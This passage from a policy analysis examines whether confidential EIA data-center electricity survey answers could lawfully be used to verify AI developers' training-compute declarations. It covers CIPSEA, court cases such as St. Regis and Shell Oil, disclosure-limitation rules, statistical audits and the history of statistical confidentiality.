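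A subpoena or court order is a more serious threat to confidentiality because a judge can enforce it. The ban on nonstatistical disclosure has no exception for either (see the previous section). OMB's guidance also forbids agencies to use other laws to get around the ban. An agency that has pledged to use information only for statistics "shall not use any other authorities it has available" to use it for something else.

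OMB put that rule in the final version after a commenter asked how CIPSEA fitted with the Privacy Act, which regulates federal records about individuals. The Privacy Act allows agencies to disclose some records for law enforcement or under a court order. The World Privacy Forum had argued that both kinds of disclosure were inappropriate for CIPSEA records, except perhaps to enforce CIPSEA itself. OMB agreed that CIPSEA did not allow the Privacy Act's nonstatistical "routine uses". It didn't rule separately on court orders, but the principle it adopted suggests that CIPSEA doesn't allow those disclosures either.

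The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). Local governments that disputed their 1980 population counts wanted address records from the Census Bureau. One requested them under FOIA, and another sought them through discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit demand evidence from each other. The Court refused both requests because it read the census law as a ban on disclosing the raw data.

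EIA could argue that courts should treat CIPSEA as they treat the census law. The census law is stricter, and CIPSEA allows disclosure with consent. But the official's subpoena would not involve consent, and it would seek identifiable answers for a purpose that CIPSEA expressly forbids. A court would very likely refuse to enforce the subpoena against EIA.

### The company's own records: open

CIPSEA protects the survey answers EIA holds, but not the electricity bills, meter readings and server inventories the company used to work them out. An enforcement agency with the legal power to demand business records can demand these, and the company can't refuse on the ground that it has already given the same numbers to EIA.

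The official might also ask the company for its copy of Form EIA-872. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar demand in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). While investigating the paper company's purchases of other businesses, the Federal Trade Commission ordered St. Regis to turn over its copies of reports it had filed with the Census Bureau. St. Regis refused. The census forms had assured companies that the government could not use their reports for taxation, investigation or regulation.

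The company lost because the court found that the census law restricted what government officials could do with the reports they received, but did not protect copies kept in a company's files. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the government was breaking its promise. Someone who had read the assurance on the form would be unlikely to have expected another agency to demand the company's copy.

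Congress changed the law the next year. The census confidentiality section of the U.S. Code, *13 USC 9*, now makes retained copies "immune from legal process". Nobody may use them as evidence or for any other purpose in a judicial or administrative proceeding without the consent of the person or business concerned. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* confirms that this protection covers reports from establishments as well as individuals.

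CIPSEA has nothing similar to the census clause, which Congress could have used as a model when it passed CIPSEA in 2002 and re-enacted it in 2019. The central rule in section 3572 covers what the agency's "officers, employees, or agents" do with the data, which is similar to the kind of restriction the court found too limited to help St. Regis.

A company could argue that broader language elsewhere in that section of the U.S. Code protects its retained copy of the form, but after *St. Regis* the official would probably win. One of the section's stated purposes is to ensure that nobody uses the information a respondent supplies "for any purpose other than a statistical purpose". Read alone, that could cover the company's own copy. But statements of purpose usually help courts interpret rules rather than create new ones, and the rules themselves restrict the agency.

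The official might not need the survey report. Even the census clause protects only copies of the report, so a company could not use it to withhold its electricity bills. The original records would also be more detailed than the survey. EIA plans to collect one set of figures per year, while a modern electricity meter may record use every hour or more often. The official could ask the company for records from the months when it says it trained the model. She could also ask the utility for its billing records or, if the company rents space in a colocation data center, ask the landlord for readings from the tenant's meter.

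The official still has one good reason to request the retained form. If it shows 200,000 megawatt-hours and the utility's bills add up to 400,000, she has found a probable lie to EIA. She is free to tell EIA because she got both documents from outside the agency, and EIA could then use the false-statement exception.

The main limit on this route is that the official must already have a company in mind and the authority to investigate it. A prosecutor with a grand jury can demand records in a criminal investigation, but an office that only receives compute declarations may have no such power unless Congress grants it. The official also can't look through EIA's survey responses to decide which companies' meters to check. CIPSEA therefore mainly prevents officials from easily screening every company.

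### Published totals: narrow

Anyone may use the totals that EIA publishes from Form EIA-872 for any purpose, including enforcement. But EIA will have to withhold any total that fails a disclosure test, such as the p-percent rule described earlier.

Take three companies whose data centers used 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) between them in one state, split 700, 250 and 50. From the total, the second company could estimate the largest company's use at 750, which is only about 7 percent too high. With p set at 10, the total fails the test:

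1,000 − 700 − 250 = 50, which is less than 0.10 × 700 = 70

EIA would therefore withhold the total. If p were 5, the requirement would fall to 35 GWh and EIA would publish it. A lower p lets EIA publish more figures, but it also lets competitors make closer estimates.

The rule assumes that the greatest threat to confidentiality comes from the second-largest company. If EIA published the 1,000 GWh total, an enforcement official could tell from it only that the largest company used between 333 and 1,000 GWh, but she might also have a good deal of other information that could narrow the range.

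If the split were 500, 300 and 200 instead, the second company's best estimate of the largest would be 700, which is 40 percent too high, so EIA would publish the total. If the two smaller companies had given the official their electricity bills, she could subtract both from the total and get exactly 500. The p-percent rule doesn't guard against a reader who has everyone else's figures. But an official who can obtain two companies' bills can usually obtain the third's, so this method would matter mainly if the third company was fighting her demand in court.

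Averages may be more useful to the official than totals. Suppose EIA reports that sites with 50 to 100 megawatts of IT capacity draw, on average, 60 percent of that capacity over the year. She knows from a planning permit that the company's site has 80 megawatts. She could estimate its average IT load at 48 megawatts and its annual use at about 420,000 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other overheads. This is lawful because it uses only public figures, but it is only a guess, because the site might have run nearly full or stood half empty.

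Form EIA-861, which utilities file, could reveal more about a single site once EIA extends it to computing loads. If a small utility served only one data center and EIA published the utility's sales to computing customers, readers would know how much electricity that data center had bought. The figure would come from the utility rather than from the data center's answers to the new survey, Form EIA-872, so CIPSEA's protection of those answers would not stop an enforcer from using it.

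EIA could prevent this by withholding the utility's figure or combining it with others. The Office of Management and Budget requires an agency that publishes confidential and public data in the same table to take "special care" that the public figures don't put the confidential ones at risk. That guidance doesn't settle how EIA should design the revised utility form. Until EIA designs the form, nobody can say how many individual sites it will reveal.

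### A statistical audit: open, but only for an overall rate

The enforcement agency could send EIA all the compute declarations instead of asking about one company. EIA staff would match each declaration to the survey answers for the sites involved, estimate how much electricity the declared computation should have needed, and count the cases where that estimate differed from the reported electricity use by more than a set margin. EIA would publish the share of declarations with a discrepancy and nothing about any particular company.

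The definition of a statistical purpose appears to permit this. EIA would describe the companies that filed declarations as a group, without identifying any of them. Staff would have to compare individual records, but so must anyone who links two datasets to produce a statistic. The comparison would become a problem if a person or agency used it to make a decision about one of the companies.

An audit of this kind would also move information in the direction that a federal commission on paperwork recommended in 1977. According to the Office of Management and Budget's account of how CIPSEA came about, the commission said that agencies should make administrative and regulatory records available for statistical use, with safeguards, but must never use statistical records for administration or regulation. In the audit, the enforcement agency would give the declarations to EIA, and EIA would not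 release any names. Under OMB's rules on linked data, the strictest relevant law would govern the combined records, so EIA could not give the matched file to the enforcement agency, even though that agency had supplied half of it.

EIA would need to prepare for the audit before it sent out the survey. Federal paperwork rules require agencies to tell respondents how they plan to use the answers. According to Voltgrid News, EIA described the purpose of Form EIA-872 as producing national statistics on data-center energy use and electricity demand. Mentioning the link to compute declarations too would be safer, and EIA could still add this while the form is going through clearance. EIA would also have to ask for enough detail to match developers to sites, including sites they rent.

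EIA's own staff could do the work, or outside researchers could as sworn agents. State governments and the Congressional Budget Office can also apply for access to confidential data for evidence building, according to EIA's notice on the procedure. EIA reported in a follow-up notice in February 2026 that it had received no comments on the proposal, and it sent the proposal to OMB for approval.

A discrepancy rate would not be the same as a rate of false declarations. Some honest companies would appear to have a discrepancy because they ran other work at the same site, and some false declarations would fall within the margin. Let m be the true share of false declarations, s the share of those that the audit catches, and f the share of honest declarations that it flags by mistake. The published rate r is then

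r = s × m + f × (1 − m), which gives m = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that EIA examines 40 declarations and finds discrepancies in 6, so r is 15 percent. If the audit catches 70 percent of false declarations (s) and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones (f), then m is 0.05 / 0.60, or about 8 percent, which is about 3 of the 40 declarations. If the audit wrongly flagged 15 percent of honest ones, the same result would be consistent with no false declarations. EIA would have to publish its estimates of s and f, or the regulator could easily misread the discrepancy rate.

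Good estimates would help the regulator decide whether an inspection program was worth its cost, or whether the rules for calculating training compute were so vague that honest companies were getting them wrong. If about 8 percent of declarations were false, inspecting 12 companies at random would find about one false declaration on average. In this example, more than half of the six flagged companies would be honest, so even a leaked list of their names would be a poor basis for penalties.

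With so few developers, a published discrepancy rate could also identify individual companies. If eight companies filed declarations and EIA reported a discrepancy rate of 100 percent, it would have identified all eight. If the rate was seven out of eight, the company without a discrepancy might know that all its competitors had one. EIA might have to combine several years of declarations, publish a range such as "under 20 percent", or publish nothing.

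Repeated requests could also defeat the protection. Suppose the regulator asked how many discrepancies there were among all 40 companies, and EIA answered 6. If she then asked about the 39 companies other than the one she suspected, and EIA answered 5, she would know that the suspected company had the sixth discrepancy. To prevent this, EIA would have to choose the groups itself before running the audit and refuse requests for other combinations.

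## The case for keeping survey answers out of enforcement

The people responsible for federal statistics generally regard the ban on enforcement use as good policy as well as law. Their fullest statement of this view is *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a handbook from the National Academies, the scientific body that advises the US government. According to the handbook, statistical agencies promise not to hand over individual records for any administrative, regulatory or judicial use, and both people and businesses must be able to trust that promise.

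OMB takes the same position, as do the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which cover data on "natural or legal persons", including companies. Supporters argue that the government should keep its promises, that companies answer more candidly when promised confidentiality, and that an agency that helps with prosecutions loses its independence.

### The promise to respondents

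A company that answers a survey under a confidentiality pledge can't take its answers back. If the government later uses them against the company, it has obtained evidence by giving a false assurance, even if the company broke the law.

*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes, from archival records, how this happened to oil companies in the 1950s. The Interior Department's Bureau of Mines collected figures from the companies on a voluntary form. If a company ticked a box refusing permission to disclose its data, the bureau promised to keep its answers confidential from everyone except defense agencies. In February 1957 Attorney General Herbert Brownell, whose department was investigating price-fixing, asked for all of Interior's petroleum files. Interior refused at first but gave in that September.

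Officials at the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, tried to stop the transfer and failed. One of them, Peyton Stapp, wrote in November 1958 that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", because he feared that companies would stop cooperating with every federal survey. A judge acquitted the 29 indicted companies in February 1960, and Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the bureau's data played any part in the trial.

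This argument is very strong for answers that companies have already given. It helps less in deciding what EIA should promise on Form EIA-872, which nobody has answered yet. If EIA printed a clear warning that enforcement agencies could read the answers, companies could object to the policy, but they couldn't say EIA had misled them. The case for keeping a new survey confidential therefore depends more on the other two arguments.

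### Candid answers

Enforcement officials have relied on the idea that companies are more candid when promised confidentiality. Ed Goldfield, an assistant director of the Census Bureau in the 1950s, recalled a visit from Federal Trade Commission staff who wanted to see companies' census forms. He refused, and suggested that they copy the questions onto a commission form and demand the answers themselves.

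In Goldfield's account, which Anderson and Seltzer quote, this didn't satisfy the visitors. They believed that companies had answered the census honestly because it guaranteed confidentiality, and that asking the same questions in the commission's name would be like asking the companies to testify against themselves. Goldfield told this story more than thirty years later and was not neutral, but the visitors' reasoning makes sense. It also implies that the method would be hard to repeat, because once companies knew that the commission read their census forms, they would answer the census as guardedly as they answered the commission.

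The same would apply to compute declarations. An official who doubts a declaration of 8 × 10^25 FLOP wants the company's survey answer because the company had no reason to adjust it. If companies knew that officials would see both documents, a dishonest company would have the same lawyers check both figures and make sure they agreed.

Honest companies might also become less helpful. In 1961 the Census Bureau's director, Richard Scammon, wrote to the Justice Department that the bureau needed figures before companies had audited them and before lawyers had considered what the figures might imply under other laws. If EIA asked how much of a site's electricity goes to cooling, an engineer with no separate meter might estimate 25 percent if only statisticians would see the answer. If a prosecutor could read the form, the company's lawyer might well tell the engineer to leave the question blank.

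A mandatory survey reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it is harder for the government to make respondents answer carefully than to make them answer at all. The National Academies say that willing cooperation lowers costs and improves accuracy even when the law requires a response. A later section examines how much worse the answers would get.

### The agency's independence

The National Academies also advise keeping statistical agencies separate from offices that regulate, enforce the law or make policy. An agency has to avoid even the appearance that someone has manipulated its figures, because few users can check them.

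If EIA regularly gave survey forms to an office that enforced AI rules, that office might soon want EIA to ask for chip counts or tenants' names, or to press certain companies harder for answers. EIA's staff might have to testify about how they had processed a form, and defense lawyers would have a reason to attack the survey's methods to discredit one number. A company that disliked EIA's national estimate could also suggest that the agency had produced it to support a prosecution.

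EIA has less protection against such pressure than some other statistical agencies. The president can remove its administrator at any time, and the National Academies consider a fixed term a stronger safeguard. But the administrator reports directly to the energy secretary and has a statutory right to publish without approval.

But EIA already helps regulators by giving other agencies company-specific answers from forms that carry its weaker confidentiality statement. This hasn't obviously discredited its statistics, so it is hard to argue that a statistical agency can never collect anything for enforcement.

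In their handbook, the National Academies accept that a statistical agency may have nonstatistical duties, but recommend that it keep them carefully apart from its statistics, perhaps in a separate office. If the agency's leaders can't find a satisfactory arrangement, the Academies say they should ask the government to give the nonstatistical work to someone else. The independence argument is therefore strongest against using one form for both statistics and enforcement.

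### How the separation became law

Statisticians use the term "functional separation" for keeping statistical uses of information apart from nonstatistical ones. OMB credits the concept to the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which Congress created in the Privacy Act of 1974 and which reported in 1977.

The commission was concerned with personal privacy, but in the United States this protection first applied to companies. Anderson and Seltzer trace the practice to late nineteenth-century statisticians who wanted businesses to answer fully. In the early 1900s the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies, asked to see manufacturers' census forms. The secretary in charge of both bureaus ordered the census director to open the files. The director refused because his bureau had promised secrecy, and the dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with the director.

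The law for the 1910 census protected manufacturers' answers, but households had only a proclamation by President Taft, which assured them that the census had nothing to do with taxation, the army or law enforcement. During the First World War, officials decided that the proclamation was not legally binding and used census answers to prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929.

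Other statistical agencies had no common rule until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its *Order Providing for the Confidentiality of Statistical Information* (1997). The order covered twelve agencies and units, and protected companies as well as people. Its definition of "statistical purpose" expressly excluded any decision about whether someone's conduct was lawful. Of the 22 comments on the draft, 17 endorsed its objectives and three questioned functional separation. One federal and two state agencies wanted access to statistical data for other uses, but OMB refused.

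The order's serious weakness was that an agency still had to disclose answers when another law required it. This mattered especially at EIA because the Justice Department had concluded in 1991 that energy statutes required the agency to share company data. OMB initially applied the order only to the EIA division that dealt with energy end use, and asked for comments on adding the rest. It noted that Congress had originally authorized many of EIA's collections partly to support energy regulation. In 2002, CIPSEA solved much of this problem by putting the separation into a statute and overriding the older energy laws for protected surveys.

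In 2014 an OMB directive set out four basic duties of statistical agencies, including protecting respondents' trust. Congress made these duties law when it re-enacted CIPSEA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* explains. OMB's detailed rules for carrying them out, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), took effect on 10 December 2024 and apply to 16 agencies and units, including all of EIA.

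Under this regulation, the Department of Energy must ensure that only EIA can grant access to its confidential statistical data. Any other official with that power must delegate it to EIA's administrator unless a statute forbids this. The administrator is therefore probably the official who must approve a disclosure to which a company has consented, the question raised earlier. The energy secretary may not read the forms unless the administrator has made the secretary an agent.

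EIA must also record who looks at the data and when. If someone gains access without authorization, EIA has to notify the energy secretary and the Chief Statistician, the OMB official who coordinates federal statistics. The administrator and the secretary then have 30 days to report in writing on what they have done to fix the problem.

The Office of Management and Budget's regulation, *5 CFR Part 1321*, appears to be still in force, since an undated online copy of the federal code lists all nine of its sections. But parts of it have yet to be tested. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, agencies have until 10 December 2026 to change rules, policies and organizational structures that hinder their duties. Inspectors general may not begin the first compliance reviews before that day.

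OMB could weaken the regulation through a new rulemaking, although CIPSEA requires it to have some regulation on the subject. The ban on using survey answers for enforcement is in the statute itself, so OMB can't repeal it.

### Census records and Japanese Americans, 1942–43

The best-known failure of this separation occurred during the Second World War, when the government forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast into inland camps. The failure began with a change in the law. In 1939 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) proposed letting intelligence agencies see individual census answers. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed the plan, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send it to Congress. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941, and his successor, J. C. Capt, revived the idea.

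At Capt's suggestion, the administration added a similar provision to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942. Section 1402 let the commerce secretary give any of the department's records, including census answers, to another agency whose head asked for them in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The provision lapsed in 1947.

The Census Bureau supplied two kinds of information about Japanese Americans. The first was block-by-block figures on where they lived in California, Arizona and five other states. These figures contained no names, but the military could use them to find Japanese American neighborhoods.

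The second was information about named individuals. In August 1943, the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, DC, while investigating reported threats against Roosevelt, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The bureau released information on 79 people within seven days. Seltzer thought the speed suggested a well-established practice, but the records he and Anderson found showed no releases of names from elsewhere in the country, HeraldNet reported.

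For decades, the bureau's leaders generally denied disclosing individual records. In 2000 Anderson and Seltzer uncovered the block-level releases, and the bureau apologized that year for sharing aggregate data with the military, according to the History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*. Proof that the bureau had also released names was harder to find because it had no record of doing so.

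The two researchers therefore searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who received requests from other agencies. They found correspondence there about the Secret Service's request, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. They published the finding in 2007. Fordham Now reported that they concluded the bureau had broken no law, since section 1402 permitted the disclosure, and that they called on the bureau to disavow its earlier denials.

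The case is good evidence for the independence argument, because a director who resisted lost his job and a more compliant one helped remove the legal protection. It is much weaker evidence that disclosure makes answers worse, because people had answered the 1940 census before the law changed and the public didn't learn until 2007 that names had been disclosed.

It is also a poor guide to how companies react. Section 1402 opened business records too, and Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes in which the Commerce Department released them or agreed to. According to letters from August 1942, three federal agencies had made at least 31 requests for confidential data in 96 days. Businesses seem to have accepted this, but the agencies mostly wanted the data for economic planning and procurement rather than to catch lawbreakers.

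### Why protect large companies?

Critics can reasonably ask why a technology company with dozens of data centers should have the same protection as a family facing internment. The company has lawyers and can challenge a penalty in court, and an official checking its compute declaration only wants to know whether it told the government the truth.

One reason to keep survey answers out of enforcement is that several years of electricity figures could show competitors how fast a company was expanding and how full its buildings were. But enforcement officials are not competitors, and EIA already shares some company data with other agencies without publishing them. The secrecy concern has some force because enforcement often ends in open court, and the officials who visited Goldfield wanted to show a judge a company's census form. However, courts can seal sensitive exhibits, so this concern supports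 careful handling more than a complete ban.

Small firms have a better claim to protection. The survey's low threshold will cover operators far smaller than the big technology companies. If a careless answer led to an investigation, a small colocation business might spend many times more on lawyers than it spent completing the form. But such firms are unlikely to host the largest training runs, and Congress could protect them while still letting enforcement agencies use the answers from sites above, say, 25 megawatts. The risk to small firms therefore doesn't justify protecting the largest operators.

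The stronger reason to protect large companies is that the statistics depend on them. Marling Ankeny, the director of the Bureau of Mines, made this point in April 1958 while trying to keep the oil companies' forms from the Justice Department. He warned that the figures would be worthless if one large firm refused to cooperate, because production was so concentrated.

The same could be true of data centers. If one operator used 20 percent of all data-center electricity and understated its use by a quarter, the national total would be 5 percent too low. If 200 small sites that together used 2 percent refused to answer, the total would be at most 2 percent too low, and EIA could estimate most of the missing amount from similar sites. EIA would have much more trouble estimating the largest operator's use, because no other company would closely resemble it.

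This argument is somewhat weaker for data centers than it was for oil. Ankeny's survey was voluntary, whereas EIA has said it plans a mandatory one, so a large operator could not lawfully refuse. It could still answer late or interpret vague questions to its advantage. EIA should also be able to compare some answers with what utilities report on Form EIA-861, and the largest sites will probably be the easiest to check.

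Ankeny also suggested that the Justice Department subpoena the oil companies directly. Subpoenaing companies directly is more practical when there are few of them. An official who had to screen all of the roughly 1,400 expected respondents would find EIA's files very useful, but one interested in the ten largest operators could write to all ten, as long as Congress had given her agency the power to demand an answer.

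## The case for letting enforcers use data the government already holds

An official who asks ten large operators for their electricity figures may be requesting numbers that EIA already has. Enforcement officials have complained about this kind of duplication since the early 1900s. They argue that asking again costs money and lets a company give two agencies different answers. Some people have added that certain dangers matter more than a survey's promise of confidentiality. Most of them wanted Congress to change the confidentiality laws, or lawyers to read those laws narrowly, rather than have agencies ignore a pledge.

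### Asking for the same figures twice

Harold Smith, director of the Bureau of the Budget, made the argument about cost in November 1942. In a letter that Anderson and Seltzer found in the archives, he complained that "the strict and rather unimaginative observance" of confidentiality was a serious obstacle to reducing duplication. When one agency refused to pass on a company's information, another had to collect it again. The next month Congress passed the Federal Reports Act, which told agencies to share more. But Smith didn't ask to use survey answers in prosecutions, and the statistical agencies thought the act let them share confidential answers only with each other.

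Edward Howrey, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wanted to use companies' answers to the Census Bureau for enforcement. In October 1953 he complained to a committee reviewing the bureau's work that his agency could legally demand the same information from companies, yet the bureau would show it only what the public could see. The FTC then had to collect the information again or do without it. Howrey asked the committee to recommend changes in law and practice. The committee replied that the bureau could not give the FTC this access, but suggested that a company could ask in writing for a copy of its form to be sent to another agency.

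Howrey's argument has some support in current law. EIA explains that the Paperwork Reduction Act allows one agency to give another confidential information, so that industry doesn't have to submit it twice, unless this would conflict with another law. Sharing answers collected under the CIPSEA pledge would create such a conflict.

Using existing data would save data centers little money. A second form with the same questions as Form EIA-872 would cost each respondent roughly another $800 a year, while a site that uses 400,000 megawatt-hours a year and pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour spends $24 million a year on electricity. Delay is probably a bigger problem, since an enforcement agency that wanted its own form would need paperwork clearance and perhaps a new law.

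### Two agencies, two answers

In 1962, Congress was deciding whether to protect the copies of census forms that companies kept. Emanuel Celler, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, thought it should instead repeal the secrecy of the original returns. He testified that enforcing the law should not become "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government". Congress decided against him that autumn.

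His complaint fits compute declarations well. The government might hold both a company's survey answer for a site and its declaration, but no official may compare them to judge the company. This protects companies that lie, but also honest ones that could look inconsistent because they ran other work at the site. An enforcement official who sees the rule as mainly helping liars therefore goes too far, but protecting liars is a real drawback of the law, and the people who defend statistical confidentiality should admit it.

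Justice Tom Clark, who had worked in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before he joined the Supreme Court, had a similar concern. "The suppression of otherwise competent evidence is serious business," he wrote to his colleagues in 1961 while they were deciding *St. Regis*. He thought courts should read secrecy laws strictly and that Congress could amend them if it disagreed.

The Justice Department and the FTC also had a more technical argument that is harder to answer. The Federal Reports Act allowed an agency to release confidential information to another agency that had authority to collect it, if criminal penalties backed that authority. Lawyers at both agencies reasoned that their agencies met this condition because they could subpoena the companies. If an agency can make a company hand over a figure, it's hard to see what the company loses when the agency gets the same figure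 from a statistician.

Clem Linnenberg, an official in the Budget Bureau's statistics division, answered in a 1945 memorandum that the Justice Department could not demand the records by itself and could only recommend that a grand jury ask a court for a subpoena. Getting the figures from a statistical agency would therefore remove a check. With a subpoena, the company also learns that someone wants its records and can object that the demand is too broad. When one agency quietly hands a file to another, the company may get neither notice nor a chance to object.

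Chief Justice Earl Warren thought the dispute in *St. Regis* was "not so terribly important" because, as he understood it, the FTC could get the same information through "spade work". If he was right, enforcers who already suspect a company lose little without access to the survey, so the best argument for access is that it would let officials screen the whole industry.

### What Warren and Hawley wanted from the survey

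On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House had arranged. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they needed, pay for grid upgrades, and make their backup generators available when electricity was scarce.

Three weeks later, Senators Warren and Hawley asked EIA for a mandatory annual survey, partly "to ensure adherence to these commitments". In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they asked for data centers' hourly, annual and peak electricity use, the prices and deposits the centers paid, and who bore the cost of grid upgrades. They also asked how much energy AI servers use compared with ordinary cloud computing. That information would be especially useful to someone checking a compute declaration, although the senators did not mention such declarations.

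They described the purpose in similar terms in April, after EIA replied that it planned a mandatory survey. In *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Senator Warren's office, 2026), they called the information "necessary to hold data center companies accountable". They also complained that data centers' contracts with utilities are often confidential and that landowners and public officials regularly have to sign nondisclosure agreements, which helps explain why they turned to a federal survey.

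Neither document mentions CIPSEA or suggests that the senators wanted EIA to break a pledge. The senators recommended that EIA make the information public. If EIA had told companies in advance that it would publish their answers, publishing them would not have broken a pledge. Eight months later EIA instead proposed a confidential survey, with results published only as totals.

Totals cannot show whether a particular company has kept its promise. Suppose two companies that signed the pledge expand in the same state:

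| Company | Extra electricity used (GWh) | New generation supplied (GWh) | Difference (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 500 | +100 |
| B | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| Both | 700 | 700 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that both companies had kept their word, although B fell short by a third. In practice, EIA would probably withhold even the bottom row because only two companies contributed to it. The agency could publish a national total, but that would mix the seven signatories with hundreds of companies that made no promises.

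The individual forms might not settle the question either. The pledge is largely about who pays, and the form may not cover prices, deposits or the cost of upgrades. Congress can ask the companies about these directly, as Warren did in an investigation she opened in December 2025. Her office reports that the investigation produced several new commitments the following month. If she and Hawley want figures for each company every year, they will probably need a disclosure law, such as the bill Representative Vindman has introduced.

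### The Antitrust Division and EIA's oil data

Congress created EIA in 1977, after an energy crisis that many lawmakers blamed partly on a lack of federal data (Lawson and Holt 2020, *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*). Congress wanted the government to know more about energy companies, and it wrote several laws that let agencies share what they learned.

The oil companies soon challenged this in court. In October 1978 EIA sent 27 energy companies Form EIA-28, a long questionnaire about their finances and operations. Staff from the Justice Department and the FTC had helped design it, partly to get information useful for antitrust work. EIA planned to show individual companies' answers to both agencies, and to the interior secretary and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. An agency that wanted the answers would have to state in writing that it needed them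 for its duties and promise to limit further disclosure. EIA would then give the company ten days' notice before handing them over.

Eight oil companies sued and lost in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1979). Judge Stapleton relied mainly on section 12 of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which provides for giving confidential company information to other federal agencies "for official use upon request". He reasoned that secrecy laws protect the commercial value of information, and that an agency receiving the data would also have to keep it from competitors. He therefore saw no reason why Congress would have given up the efficiency of sharing.

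Stapleton also rejected the companies' complaint that EIA was collecting antitrust evidence under the pretence of making energy policy. Congress had told energy officials to promote competition in the industry, so he thought information about competition was energy information. That argument would be harder to make about how much computation a company used to train a model. He also saw no problem with the enforcers helping to design the form, noting that EIA appeared to have rejected more than half of their suggestions.

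The companies appealed and lost again in *Shell Oil Company v. the Department of Energy* (Third Circuit, 1980), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Lewis Powell dissented from the refusal in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1981). He pointed out that the companies had to respond to 7,200 individual requests for information, and that prosecutors might receive facts that legal safeguards would have kept them from demanding directly. He wrote that EIA's power to collect data "should not become a blanket discovery authority" for the Justice Department and the FTC. Linnenberg had made the same objection, and Stapleton had answered only part of it, leaving the companies to raise their rights in whatever case the enforcers might later bring.

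EIA broke no promise in *Shell*, however, because it had never declared the answers confidential before it collected them, and it sent out the form with its plans for sharing the answers.

The dispute that led to section 3564(d) began about ten years later. Heating oil prices jumped in December 1989, and gasoline prices rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Antitrust Division began gathering data on gasoline four days after the invasion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Justice Orders Data on US Gasoline Prices*. The division's head, James Rill, later sent companies civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over information before the government has filed a case. He said the division would also keep collecting price and supply data from government sources.

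The Justice Department asked EIA for individual companies' data. According to Anderson and Seltzer, EIA refused because it believed a statistical agency's company data should not be used for law enforcement. The Justice Department disagreed, and its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, considered the question.

On 20 March 1991 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that EIA had to hand over the data. According to EIA's summary, the lawyers read the Federal Energy Administration Act to require the agency to give company-specific data to the Justice Department, or any other federal agency, that requested it for official use, which could include enforcing federal law. This went further than *Shell*, where the judge had held only that EIA was allowed to share. The office left the opinion, along with a substantial number of others, out of its preliminary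 volume for that year (Office of Legal Counsel, 1991). EIA's short summary gives little idea of how the lawyers dealt with the objections.

The Justice Department won the legal argument but closed its investigation without getting the data. The issue reached Congress in a report on oil prices by the audit office, GAO (1993), which included several agencies' views on the availability of EIA's data for antitrust enforcement. EIA came to treat the opinion as settled, which explains the weaker confidentiality statement on some of its forms.

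FTC staff defended enforcers' interests again in 2001, when EIA proposed to keep more data on individual power plants from the public. In comments summarized in a press release (FTC 2001), the staff warned that this could make state and federal law enforcement less effective. Antitrust agencies used the plant figures in computer models of the grid, for example to judge whether two power companies should merge. The staff suggested that if EIA went ahead anyway, it could give selected agencies access to the data it withheld from the public. This would not have broken any CIPSEA pledge, because none existed yet.

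The following year, Congress rejected that arrangement for some surveys when it passed CIPSEA. Section 3564(d), as it is now numbered, lists section 12, the basis for the *Shell* decision, among the laws that nobody may use to obtain EIA's protected statistical answers. But Congress left the 1991 reading in place for every EIA form without the pledge.

### Dangers that outweigh a promise

Nobody in the public debate over Form EIA-872 appears to have argued that the risks of AI justify overriding CIPSEA, but someone could, and Congress has accepted that kind of argument before. A bill to let defense agencies use individual census reports passed the Senate in 1941 but stalled in a House committee. Congress opened the records in March 1942, less than four months after Pearl Harbor.

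In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which opened the records of the National Center for Education Statistics to terrorism investigations. The center surveys students, teachers and schools. Under section 508 of the act, the Attorney General or a senior deputy can ask a court, without notifying the other side, to order the education secretary to provide identifiable records. The application must certify that specific facts give reason to believe the records are relevant to investigating or prosecuting terrorism. Investigators may use the records as evidence at trial, under guidelines meant to protect confidentiality.

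Congress wrote this exception into a new education research law in November 2002, about six weeks before CIPSEA became law. The same Congress gave prosecutors access to one set of survey answers while closing many others to them. Its members evidently thought that terrorism investigations could justify overriding a promise of confidentiality, but that ordinary law enforcement could not.

An exception for AI could work the same way. An official who believed that a developer was secretly training a dangerous model would take her evidence to a judge and ask for the site's survey answers. But if she had enough evidence to satisfy the judge, she could probably get a warrant or subpoena for the company's own records, which would be more detailed. Screening everyone's answers would be more useful to her, but the requirement for specific facts would rule it out. If Congress dropped that requirement,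 it would open every respondent's answers to enforcers, including those of companies that train no models.

The survey would also be slow for an emergency, because an official might learn about a training run many months after it had ended.

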